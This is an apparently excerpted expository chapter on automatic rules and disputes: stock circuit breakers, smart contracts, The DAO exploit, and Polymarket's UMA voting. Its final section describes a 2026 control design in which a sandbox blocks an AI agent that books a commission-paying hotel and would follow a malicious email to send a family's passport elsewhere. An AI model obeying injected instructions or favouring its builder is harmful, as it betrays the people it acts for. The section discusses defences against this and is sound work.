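Because the reference price moves, the bands respond more to the speed of a fall than to its size. Suppose a large stock loses 1 per cent a minute, with trades spread evenly over time. Its price stays only about 3 per cent below the five-minute average, so it never touches the 5 per cent band, yet after half an hour it has lost 26 per cent. The market-wide breaker has a fixed reference, so it would eventually be triggered if the whole index declined this way, but its thresholds are the same for slow and sudden declines.

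Whether the bands appear to work depends on what researchers measure and what they compare the bands with. Moise and Flaherty, who worked at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, found no reduction in cancelled trades, which they used as a sign of obvious pricing errors, compared with the simpler single-stock halts that the bands replaced. In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges point to other studies that found the bands reduced volatility, which was the SEC's reason for making them permanent in 2019. Both findings can be true, since the bands could reduce volatility without preventing more errors than the earlier halts did.

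### How 250 points became a smaller fall

The first market-wide rule, introduced in October 1988, set its thresholds in points of the Dow. A 250-point fall stopped trading for one hour, and a 400-point fall stopped it for two. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), a committee of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators, later traced what happened to those thresholds as share prices rose.

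| Date | Dow level | First trigger | Second trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | about 2,100 | 250 points = 12% | 400 points = 19% |
| July 1996 | about 5,600 | 250 points = 4.5% | 400 points = 7% |
| January 1997 | about 6,500 | 350 points = 5.4% | 550 points = 8.5% |
| 27 October 1997 | 7,715 | 350 points = 4.5% | 550 points = 7.1% |

The level for October 1997 is the previous day's close, and the earlier levels are calculated from the percentages. The triggers stayed the same between 1988 and 1996, but the percentage fall needed to stop the market shrank by almost two-thirds. Under pressure from regulators, the exchanges raised the triggers in January 1997. Within nine months, rising prices had brought the first trigger back to the 4.5 per cent that had worried the regulators. By then, a 12 per cent trigger would have required a fall of about 926 points.

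The committee that proposed the rule had foreseen this. In an earlier report, in May 1988, it expected quarterly reviews to keep the triggers near 12 and 20 per cent. But no formula adjusted them automatically, and any change required agreement among competing stock and futures exchanges and approval from two regulators. In October 1996 the regulators were still urging the exchanges to agree.

The threshold for a less famous NYSE rule drifted further. From 1988 the rule restricted index arbitrage, a kind of computerised trading that exploits price gaps between shares and futures, whenever the Dow moved 50 points in a day. That was about 2.5 per cent at first, and the exchange's original proposal let it adjust the number to stay near that percentage, but it never did. In 1991 the SEC made the rule permanent, partly because it took effect only about twice a month, which seemed reasonable. By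 early 1998, 50 points was as little as 0.6 per cent of the Dow, and a restriction meant for unusual days was taking effect more than once per trading session on average.

### An unnecessary halt and a missed one

On 27 October 1997 the Dow reached the 350-point trigger at 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for the first time under the rule. Prices fell quickly after trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., and the Dow reached the 550-point trigger at 3:30 p.m. That required a one-hour halt, which would have run past the close, so the market shut for the day. The next day the Dow rose 4.7 per cent.

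The President's Working Group treated both halts as mistakes. The first was a false alarm. It followed a fall of 4.5 per cent, which had happened on 11 earlier days since 1945. Brokers were not short of cash, most firms had few problems carrying out orders, and there was little sign of panic. Most traders simply waited during the half-hour halt.

Part of the problem was that the market had changed. By then the NYSE could handle five times the trading volume of October 1987, and better arrangements for settling trades had reduced the risk that one firm's failure would spread. A given percentage fall was therefore less dangerous than in 1988, so even a rule written in percentages from the start would have needed review.

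The revision took six months. Regulators met the exchanges in November 1997 and testified to a Senate subcommittee in January. The exchanges then proposed new rules, which the SEC and the futures regulator approved in April 1998. The new triggers were falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in the Dow, and the exchanges converted these percentages into points every quarter using the Dow's average over the previous month. The stated aim was to stop trading only in declines of historic size. A 10 per cent fall after 2:30 p.m. would no longer cause a halt, so that such a halt would not disrupt the close.

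The opposite error occurred in the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 per cent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and trading continued. The fall was below the 10 per cent threshold, and at that time of day even a 10 per cent fall would not have triggered a halt. Connault reports a consensus afterwards that a halt would have been better.

The exchanges therefore proposed the present triggers of 7, 13 and 20 per cent, which the SEC approved on 31 May 2012. The exchanges also shortened the halts, moved the afternoon cut-off to 3:25 p.m. and began recalculating the trigger levels daily. As the benchmark, they replaced the Dow with the S&P 500, which covers more companies and matches the most important futures contract. The MWCB Working Group describes the new percentages as, in effect, splitting the difference between some triggers that had proved too low and others that had proved too high.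 The rule remained a pilot until after the halts of 2020. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021) records the NYSE's application to make it permanent.

A daily formula now keeps the thresholds at a constant percentage, as the quarterly reviews of 1988 were supposed to do. People still choose the percentage, but they no longer have to meet to maintain it.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

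A published threshold could change the behaviour it is used to measure. If traders expect the market to close, they may sell early, while they still can, and their selling may trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Traders who expect a pause may also do the opposite and wait for it.

The first test, in October 1997, produced different evidence for each trigger. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow came within seven points of the first trigger and then recovered by about 70, which is hard to reconcile with a magnet effect. The evidence for such an effect looks stronger at the second trigger. Shares in the S&P 500 had been falling by 0.01 per cent a minute in the morning and 0.03 per cent in the early afternoon. After the reopening they fell by 0.10 per cent a minute until the market shut. The President's Working Group saw signs of a magnet effect but would not draw a firm conclusion from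 one event, partly because the decline slowed just before the trigger.

Critics of circuit breakers most often cite the case of China. On 4 January 2016 its exchanges began to halt trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall in the main index and to close for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market closed early that day and again on 7 January, within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the scheme after four trading days. Later that year an advisory subcommittee to the SEC cited evidence that selling in China had intensified as the fall neared 7 per cent, and recommended raising the first American trigger to 10 per cent.

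The United States kept its 7 per cent trigger, and in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the S&P 500 reached it four times.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group compared the four days when circuit breakers halted trading with January 2020 and with the other days between 24 February and 1 May. It measured how much quoted prices moved from second to second, how many shares traded in the reopening auctions, and how quickly stocks reopened. Prices were unusually volatile on the four days, but after each halt volatility soon fell to about the level of the other days in that turbulent period. Every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end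 of each halt.

The group also found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent. On 11 March the index fell 6.1 per cent without reaching the 7 per cent trigger. On 16 March it came within a percentage point of the 13 per cent trigger before reversing. On all four halt days the index fell further after trading resumed, which suggested to the group that prices were moving independently of the triggers.

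*New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, reaches a similar conclusion from detailed records of trades and quotes. It covers companies near the bottom of the S&P 500 and others just outside it. In both groups, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after the halts. Shortly before the halts, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading rather than rush to sell. However, firms that stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a single-stock one.

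These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The halts covered every stock at once, so neither study had a comparable market that stayed open. Halts also begin at extreme moments, so some calming would probably have followed without them. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after index futures had hit their overnight limit, which left hardly any time to observe trading as the market approached the threshold. The market approached it gradually only on 18 March. Both studies also came from organisations that represent exchanges, and exchanges have an interest in showing that their safeguards work.

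The studies may disagree mostly because they tested different designs. Traders have little reason to rush before a 15-minute pause, but a strong one if they may be unable to sell until the next day. In China, and in New York in 1997, the trigger that apparently attracted selling was the one that ended the day's trading, and it was less than three percentage points beyond the first trigger. In March 2020 the gap was 13 points, and the index never came close to the trigger that would have ended the day. The American results from March 2020 are decent evidence that a brief halt does not attract selling, but we cannot infer from them how traders would behave close to a 20 per cent fall. The MWCB Working Group drew no conclusion about that level either.

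### Korea's halts and America's longer trading day

South Korea halts stock trading for 20 minutes after a fall of 8 per cent and again at 15 per cent, and ends trading for the day at 20 per cent. In 2026 it used the 8 per cent halt repeatedly. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) called the halt of 13 July the year's seventh. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) describes another on 28 July, and The Korea Times reported one more the next day.

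In the United States, by contrast, the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent within a day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021. Percentage thresholds adjust for rising prices, but the same percentage fall can be a once-in-a-generation event in one market and a monthly event in another. Two semiconductor companies, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, drove the Korean fall of 28 July, with losses of 9 and 11 per cent. If a few volatile companies come to dominate an index, halts will become more frequent even if the threshold stays the same. Unlike the American rule, the Korean rule requires a fall to last more than a minute before trading stops, so a momentary dip or a single bad reading cannot set off the breaker.

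On the evening of Sunday 6 December 2026, US exchanges that used to close overnight began trading through the night. They now trade from 9 p.m. until 8 p.m. the next day, five days a week, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US stock markets launch overnight trading* (2026) reports. The move mostly serves overseas investors, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026).

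Longer trading hours make the previous close a worse starting point. The market-wide rule measures declines from the 4 p.m. close but takes effect only at 9:30 a.m., and shares can now trade on an exchange for all but one of the hours in between. If prices fall 8 per cent overnight on news from Asia, the breaker does nothing until the morning, when it stops American investors from trading after others have had all night to sell. If prices rise 5 per cent overnight, they must then fall by more than 11 per cent to reach the trigger, which is set 7 per cent below the previous close.

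For single stocks, the exchanges have dealt with part of this problem. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), issued on 5 August, sets overnight bands from two reference prices, the official close and the last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20 per cent below the lower price, and the upper limit is 20 per cent above the higher one. Suppose a stock closes at $50 and drops to $40 by 7:45 p.m. after bad results. It can trade overnight between $32 and $60. If the close were the only reference, the lower limit would be $40, and the stock could not trade any lower overnight.

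Trading in a stock does not pause automatically when it reaches an overnight limit. Staff at the exchange that lists the stock can decide to halt it, and it then stays halted for the rest of the overnight session. The exchanges call these bands temporary and plan to replace them once they have data on overnight trading, which made up 0.8 per cent of volume in the second quarter of 2026. The amendment does not change the market-wide rule.

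The exchanges had already considered adapting the circuit-breaker rule to events before the opening. After the first halt of March 2020, some members of an industry task force doubted that it made sense to stop trading so early in the day. They discussed applying the rule only from 9:45 a.m. and setting a higher threshold for the first minutes. By the fourth halt, traders had grown used to the rule, and the task force decided that familiarity, certainty and simplicity mattered more than fitting the rule more closely to events before the opening.

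### Why mistakes here are cheap

Designers of stock-market circuit breakers have several advantages that designers of nuclear retaliation systems lack. A needless halt usually delays trading by 15 minutes. Investors keep their shares, can submit new orders for the reopening and know when it will come. The index, the threshold and the time of the halt are public, so critics can reconstruct an error to the second, which is how Connault found the four-minute lag. Exchanges can also learn by experiment, because a bad threshold does limited damage before they replace it.

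A needless halt can still do harm. The President's Working Group warned that the early close of October 1997 could have caused severe losses if it had fallen on a day when many derivatives expired, because firms could not have adjusted their positions. A missed halt can do more harm than a needless one, since people go on trading at absurd prices. Exchanges can cancel such trades afterwards, as they did on the evening of 6 May 2010, but they needed another threshold to decide which ones. They chose 60 per cent, so an investor who had sold at 59 per cent below the earlier price could not get the trade cancelled under that cut-off.

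## Smart contracts and disputes over what happened

After the flash crash of 2010, the exchanges could cancel bad trades because they controlled the records. People who build smart contracts usually want enforcement that nobody can cancel. A smart contract is a program that holds digital money or other property and pays it out when events meet conditions written into the code. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger with identical copies on thousands of computers. Every computer runs the same code on the same inputs and gets the same result, so no single owner can hold back a payment or change a past entry. Many smart contracts are not contracts in the legal sense, and some have no written terms apart from the code.

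### How a program forecloses on a loan

Suppose a borrower deposits 10 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, when one ether costs $3,000. She uses this $30,000 as collateral to borrow $20,000 in a digital currency tied to the dollar. Once the debt exceeds 80 per cent of the collateral's value, the program lets anyone liquidate the loan by repaying part of it and taking some of the collateral in return. The loan reaches that point when the price of ether drops below $2,500.

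The price then falls to $2,400. A stranger repays half the debt, $10,000, and the program gives him ether worth $10,500.

| | Ether price | Collateral | Debt | Debt as share of collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan begins | $3,000 | 10 ether, $30,000 | $20,000 | 67% |
| Threshold | $2,500 | 10 ether, $25,000 | $20,000 | 80% |
| Before liquidation | $2,400 | 10 ether, $24,000 | $20,000 | 83% |
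| After liquidation | $2,400 | 5.625 ether, $13,500 | $10,000 | 74% |

A smart contract on Ethereum runs only when somebody sends it a transaction, so the designers use bonuses like the stranger's 5 per cent to pay outsiders to watch for bad loans. The borrower loses $500 and cannot appeal to anyone. In exchange, she could borrow without a credit check from lenders who do not know her name and will never need to sue her.

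The trigger depends on a price from outside the program. If a faulty source reported $2,400 for a minute while ether was trading at $3,000, the code would still run as written, and the stranger would receive 4.375 ether, worth $13,125, for his $10,000.

### The DAO and the rewritten ledger

In the spring of 2016, thousands of people sent ether worth about $150 million to The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation"), an investment fund on Ethereum with no managers. Members would vote on which projects to finance, and anyone who disagreed could leave by moving their share into a new fund. The DAO's published terms gave the code priority over any description of it in ordinary language.

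The code for leaving the fund mistakenly sent out a member's ether before reducing the member's recorded balance. A member could be another program, which could respond to an incoming payment by requesting the same payment again before the balance changed. On 17 June 2016 an unknown attacker used this loop to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million, into a new fund. Reducing the balance first would have prevented this.

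The code allowed every step the attacker took. Someone writing as the attacker claimed the ether as a legitimate gain under The DAO's own terms, in an open letter that nobody could authenticate. The members had understood the exit as a way to take out their own share once. The attacker had a case only if the terms were read literally, without regard to the exit's purpose. Fuller's example of the truck on the pedestal raises the same conflict between a rule's wording and its purpose.

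The attacker could not spend the ether at once, because The DAO's code locked money in a new fund for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write a new version of the network's software, which moved the money to a contract that let members withdraw what they had paid in. Programmers call this a hard fork, because computers that do not install the new version continue with a separate ledger. Most of the network switched on 20 July 2016. No official could order this override, which worked only because enough people chose to run the new software.

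A minority refused and kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic. Few of them thought the attacker deserved the money, but they argued that a ledger is worth having only if nobody can alter it, however good the reason. Once a majority has reversed one transaction, governments and later majorities can ask for other reversals, and users then have to consider who is popular or well connected before relying on a contract. The minority also objected to the procedure, because some people close to the rescue had ties to The DAO and only a small fraction of all ether took part in the informal vote that supporters cited.

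Ethereum has not had the many reversals that the objectors feared. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled code that hundreds of digital wallets depended on, freezing more than 500,000 ether, and the community declined to restore it. The wallets' owners could fairly ask why The DAO's members had got help and they had not. The objectors were right that an override without a written rule for its use tends to favour whoever has enough support at the time.

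### Why a program needs an oracle

People argued about what The DAO's code meant, but not about what had happened, because the ledger recorded every transfer. Most agreements, however, concern events outside the blockchain. A program on a blockchain can use only the data stored there, so a service called an oracle has to add the facts about those events.

An automatic oracle is well suited to establishing some facts. Polymarket, a site where people bet on news events, takes bets on whether bitcoin will rise or fall within a set period. According to Polymarket's documentation, the program that settles these bets compares two average prices from the data service Chainlink, one from the start of the period and one from the end. Bets on "Up" win if the second average is at least as high as the first. The same observations always produce the same result, and there is no procedure for disputing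 it.

A price feed can't settle questions such as whether a president wore a suit. *Resolution patterns*, a guide for programmers on another blockchain, Sui, describes the usual solution. Someone proposes an answer and puts up money to back it, and the answer stands unless someone else puts up money to challenge it. Programmers call this an optimistic oracle because it presumes the answer is correct. Polymarket has used one called UMA since 2022.

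### How UMA settles a bet

A Yes share on Polymarket pays $1 if the answer turns out to be Yes and nothing otherwise. A price of 30 cents therefore suggests that traders put the probability at about 30 per cent. Each market has written rules that name an end date, a source for the answer and sometimes the treatment of awkward cases. After the event, Polymarket describes this procedure:

1. **Proposal.** Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
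2. **Challenge window.** Anyone can dispute the proposal within two hours by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the outcome stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. **Second proposal.** A dispute starts a new round with another proposal and another window.
4. **Debate and vote.** A second dispute sends the question to the holders of UMA's digital token. They argue on the chat platform Discord for a day or two and then vote for about 48 hours, with one vote per token.
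5. **Payment.** The program pays the holders of winning shares.

An undisputed bet settles in about two hours, while a fully disputed one takes four to six days. According to the documentation, anyone can make a proposal, but Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reports that UMA restricted proposals to 37 vetted addresses in August 2025.

Voters on the losing side forfeit part of the tokens they have staked, and the winners share the proceeds, which is meant to make dishonest voting expensive. But the program has no independent record of the truth, so it can only compare votes. A voter who is sure the answer is Yes, but expects 80 per cent of the votes to go to No, protects her tokens by voting No. This does little harm when the facts are plain, because each voter expects the others to choose the plain answer. In an unclear case, voters need something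 else to agree on, such as an earlier ruling or the view of a large token holder.

Voters can also look to Polymarket itself, which may publish a clarification after betting has begun. Polymarket promises in its documentation that clarifications "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question". In a July 2026 security audit, OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed a new program that links Polymarket to UMA. The program adds each clarification to a permanent list, but the clarification does not change the question the voters formally decide. Voters follow clarifications out of habit. Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications*, a handbook for users of the site, explains that voters generally set their own arguments aside when Polymarket has issued one.

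Devor (2026), in *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, describes a dispute over whether Donald Trump talked to Xi Jinping in March 2026, on which traders had bet about $12 million. Trump told reporters that the two had spoken about the Iran war, but Chinese state media never confirmed a March conversation. A voter with about a tenth of the votes announced a Yes vote on Discord, and the odds of Yes rose to 96.5 per cent without any fresh news. Polymarket then clarified that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, and the bet resolved as No.

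The handbook adds that Polymarket sometimes words a clarification narrowly enough to keep trading active. The company therefore has its own interest in how and when it interprets a rule. According to OpenZeppelin's audit, people can also intervene in the automatic procedure. Administrators can change the bond size or window length for a single question, and a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can settle a stuck market.

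### Did Zelenskyy wear a suit?

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had dressed in military style since Russia's invasion in 2022. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* recounts that he promised to wear a *kostium* once the war was over, a Ukrainian word that covers business suits but also uniforms and matching outfits. Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces the terms of the bet, which was to pay Yes if he was "photographed or videotaped wearing a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025". The images had to be authentic, and both taken and released within that period. The answer was to come from "a consensus of credible reporting".

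In late June, Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in what 404 Media describes as a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt. Someone proposed resolving the market as Yes, and someone else disputed the proposal. In the vote of 4 July, No received 93.25 per cent and Yes 5.44 per cent, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, and the market closed as No four days later.

Trading volume reached $242 million. That figure counts every purchase and sale, so it is larger than the sum that changed hands at the end, but 404 Media reported that more than $160 million was at stake shortly before the decision. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* calculates that over 57 per cent of the volume came in the last six days, after the period for wearing the suit had ended, when traders were betting on how the voters would classify a jacket.

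The photographs were public and fell within the deadline, but the rule did not define "suit", which makes this one of Hart's unsettled cases. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition, but that most people would not think of it as a suit. Naming credible reporting as the source did not help much, since reporters had no better definition than anyone else.

The voters had set a precedent in May, when they decided that a similar outfit was not a suit, and experienced traders expected them to follow it. Yes shares never rose above 20 cents in the final days. Consistency is a virtue in an adjudicator, but here it had given "suit" a narrower meaning that a newcomer could not find in the rule.

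A year later, a dispute over a requirement that peace be "permanent" held up even more money. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports disagreement over whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran met that requirement. In this case, people also disagreed about the evidence. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling* quotes the objection that the rule required public announcements from both governments and that Washington never made one.

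### The Ukraine minerals deal

Another market would pay out on Yes if, by 31 March 2025, the United States and Ukraine agreed to any deal "that explicitly involves Ukrainian rare earth elements". Under the rule in Struct's *Ukraine agrees to give Trump rare earth metals before April*, an announcement was enough, whether or not the deal took effect. The outcome was to be decided using official information from the two governments.

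In late February officials said that terms had been agreed, but the signing fell through after Trump and Zelenskyy quarrelled at the White House. In March, with no final agreement in place, the token holders voted on a proposal to settle the bet as Yes, and Yes won. Yellow reports that one wallet cast about a quarter of the votes. Reports of the bet's volume range from $7 million to $9 million.

Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* records that Polymarket had already clarified that it was too early to settle the market, but the voters went against this clarification. Polymarket admitted that the result contradicted both its users' expectations and its own clarification, and called the situation unprecedented. It still refused refunds, saying "this wasn't a market failure".

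The rule relied on official information from two governments, and the adjudicator acted as though that evidence existed when neither had announced a concluded deal. The word "agree" was a little loose, and a defender of the result could say that February's negotiators had agreed, but that reading is weak given the rule's reliance on official information. Voters also could have waited, since nearly a week of March remained before the deadline.

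The two governments signed a minerals agreement on 30 April. By then Polymarket had opened a second market, for April, with a tighter rule. Struct's *Trump x Ukraine mineral deal signed before May* shows that this market required a deal that both parties had "officially signed or otherwise formally adopted". This was a proper revision because traders could read the new condition before they bet. It fixed the vague wording, but it did not prevent a single voter from holding a quarter of the votes.

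### A sale in May, a filing in June

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is best known for its enormous bitcoin holdings. Under a Polymarket rule, a market would pay Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on 31 May 2026. On 1 June, the company reported in a routine SEC filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May.

Cross reports in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* that the market was still open and the price of Yes jumped to 81 cents within hours. Polymarket then posted a clarification that nothing had confirmed a sale before the deadline, and added: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price of Yes fell to almost nothing. One trader, who had bought heavily after reading the filing, says he lost $500,000. Traders disputed two proposals to resolve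 the market as No, which sent the question to the token holders. They had not yet voted when Cross wrote, but she treats the result as a loss for the Yes side. She gives the volume as $175.2 million, while The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) puts it at just over $60 million.

The sale clearly happened on time, and the evidence for it was about as strong as it could be, but that evidence arrived a day late. The Strategy rule set a deadline for the sale but none for the proof. Polymarket had set a deadline for proof before, in the 2025 suit market, which required the pictures to be released within the period.

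Without a cut-off on evidence, a market can never safely close as No, since a sale in May might come to light in August, and traders' shares would stay tied up in the meantime. That justifies writing a cut-off into the rule at the start, or allowing a fixed number of days for filings. Polymarket instead added the cut-off after the filing, which changed which facts counted as a sale after people had paid for their shares. Versions of the same bet with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December had already settled as Yes without a dispute, because of the same sale that did not count for May.

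Proof can also be uncertain when a transfer takes place on the blockchain. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) describes a bet on activity in the wallets of Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. On 6 December 2026 the bet was in final review after two proposals to resolve it as Yes were disputed. The ledger records every movement of bitcoin but not the owner's name, so the bet's rule uses labels from Arkham, a private data company, as a proxy for wallet ownership.

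### Voters with money on the answer

Under UMA's rules, people may vote on bets they have placed themselves. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal investigated how common this is. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026) describes the case of Garrick Wilhelm, a Canadian who bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire. Israel made a truce with the Lebanese government instead, and 87 per cent of the token votes were for treating this as a deal with Hezbollah.

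*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises the newspaper's analysis of blockchain data, which linked at least 60 per cent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. The ten largest wallets held more than half the votes in most disputes. By mid-May 2026, more than 1,150 markets had gone to dispute that year, more than in all of 2025.

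Devor, writing in Barron's, found conflicts far more often. In a random sample of 50 disputed markets, 36 had voters with active bets, and in every case those voters had voted the way they had bet. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 72 per cent and 20 per cent, since a sample of 50 has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. The two teams probably linked wallets or counted stakes differently, and they covered different periods.

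A vote that matches a bet doesn't prove dishonesty. Somebody who sincerely thinks that a truce with Lebanon counts as a ceasefire with Hezbollah will bet on it and vote for it. One voter who admitted to regularly doing both told the Journal that the alternative to knowledgeable traders with a conflict of interest was "morons" without one. The argument has some merit, since few people without a stake would spend the time to follow these disputes. But courts face the same difficulty with expert judges and still require them to step aside when they have a conflict of interest.

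Polymarket replied that only about 0.2 per cent of its markets lead to a UMA vote. That is a fair point about ordinary bets, but disputed ones tend to be large. Outlook Money's *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes* reports that Bloomberg counted 230 disputed contracts in April 2026, with a combined trading volume of over $1 billion.

The company also told Barron's that the penalty for incorrect votes gives people a strong reason to vote for a verifiable outcome whatever bets they hold. Whether it does depends on how much they have staked and how much they have bet. Suppose a voter has staked $100,000 in tokens and would lose 1 per cent of them, or $1,000, for being in the minority. If she also holds Yes shares that would pay $50,000, she gains on average from voting Yes when her vote raises the chance of a Yes result by more than 2 percentage points. A larger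 bet lowers that threshold. The penalty also applies to honest voters who end up in the minority, so it punishes disagreeing with the majority rather than being wrong.

UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, answered that the votes Barron's had identified did not alter any outcome. His answer covers only the direct effect of those votes. A voter can also move the odds, as one large voter did in the Trump–Xi bet just by announcing a position on Discord. In 2025 Lambur had also rejected accusations of manipulation over the suit, and The Defiant found no proof of any.

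UMA's designers assume that buying control of a vote would cost more than it could earn. In mid-2025 the ten largest voters held about 6.5 million tokens. The Defiant put that at 30 per cent of the usual turnout, which implies a turnout of roughly 22 million tokens. At the May 2026 price of 51 cents, 22 million tokens would cost about $11 million. A buyer would push the price up and might be left with worthless tokens, but $11 million is small compared with the largest bets.

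Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, conceded in March 2026 that the process was "messy" and promised fixes. Cross reports that work on a replacement has since been on hold. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covered a lawsuit alleging that the process can be manipulated.

Other betting sites decide outcomes differently. Kalshi, an American competitor, settles its own disputes under rules that it files with a federal regulator. On Hyperliquid, the operators of the blockchain run software that reads a data source chosen in advance. Some people want language models to decide, though that depends on how reliable such judges are. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) study the idea on UMA's cases in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* Any of these methods would remove the anonymous voters with bets, but a trader in May still would not have known whether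 "sells" meant "sells and discloses".

Polymarket has occasionally refunded traders at its own expense when it thought a vote was wrong. It did so in 2024, after token holders decided that the available evidence did not show Barron Trump's involvement in launching a digital currency. Lambur told DL News that the case was ambiguous and that No was the least bad answer. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket and UMA* explains that such refunds have become rarer as the company has turned to clarifications, which let it influence the vote beforehand. Unlike a refund, which the company pays for and which leaves the rule unchanged, a clarification costs the company nothing and can cause people who relied on the rule to lose money.

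### Proof before every action

Two designs from 2026 are meant to make automated agreements more dependable, mostly for AI agents, which are programs that make purchases, bookings and other decisions for people. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) addresses the risk that an agent will misread its instructions, fall for a malicious email, or favour the company that built it. It proposes letting the agent act only when it can prove that the action complies with the agreement.

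The parties first write their agreement in a formal language, with clauses that must hold at every moment and a goal that releases payment. The agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which also holds any money or documents the agreement covers. Before each action, the Airlock uses the clauses, a description of what the action can do and the information the agent has to compute the exact statement the agent must prove. The agent has to find a proof, which may be hard, but the Airlock only has to check it. A small program does the checking, and the action runs only if the proof is valid.

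The main example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Spending must stay within €2,000, the passport may go only to the consulate, and every hotel needs a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agency earns €300 when the trip is booked and the visa granted. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same 5 because the Airlock has recorded the first answer. Later the agent reads an email telling it to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock blocks that too. It can block both actions without detecting the commission or the fraud.

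Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout for any agent, and they checked the core of the theory with the proof assistant Lean. The proof depends on some assumptions, chiefly that the Airlock's software works and that the descriptions of the actions match what really happens. If those assumptions hold, the guarantee is much stronger than testing can provide. A clause that no member may withdraw more than their balance would have stopped the attack on The DAO if someone had written one.

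The proof covers only what the parties wrote, and Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement can't repair an agreement with the wrong terms. Their own example has a small flaw of this kind, because its goal formula requires a booking for each of nights 1, 2 and 3 but doesn't require the same hotel. Unless the booking tool happened to prevent it, an agent could book three hotels in three different towns, which a family would call absurd, and still prove that it had finished the job.

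The hotel rating has a different weakness, because no formula can define a hotel that suits a family. The parties instead choose a language model and a set of instructions when they sign, and the contract treats the model's answer as the truth, as it would treat UMA's. Fixing the model in advance and recording its answers stops anyone from changing the standard halfway through, a protection Polymarket's traders lacked. But it also means that a mistaken rating of 8 stands for the life of the contract.

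### Code for the clauses that suit it

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, worry instead that nobody may be legally answerable for what an AI agent does. They propose a register that ties each agent to an identifiable person or company. Every registered agent would operate under a "smart legal instrument", a legal document that a computer checks whenever the agent acts.

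Code in such an instrument enforces only the clauses the parties have approved for it, and the rest stay in natural language. In a purchasing agreement, for example, a program could block any payment above $5,000, but someone would still have to interpret a duty to choose suppliers with reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues treat exact clauses separately from those requiring a judgement about meaning, much as Hart separated a rule's core from its penumbra. An instrument can also include a clause that applies the legislation and court decisions in force at the time of the act.

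This architecture is meant to provide less certainty about conduct than a proof does, but more about responsibility. If the register works, a court can find out who authorised the agent and which terms applied. The clause on current law would also keep an old agreement from running on repealed rules. However, the same agreement can then permit an act one day and forbid it the next, even though neither party has changed the wording. Blycha and colleagues list drafting among the architecture's limits and empirical validation as an open question.

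Approving a clause also does not prove that people agree on what it covers, or that the program matches the sentence beside it. Such a mismatch could easily have happened with Wiles's satellite rule.

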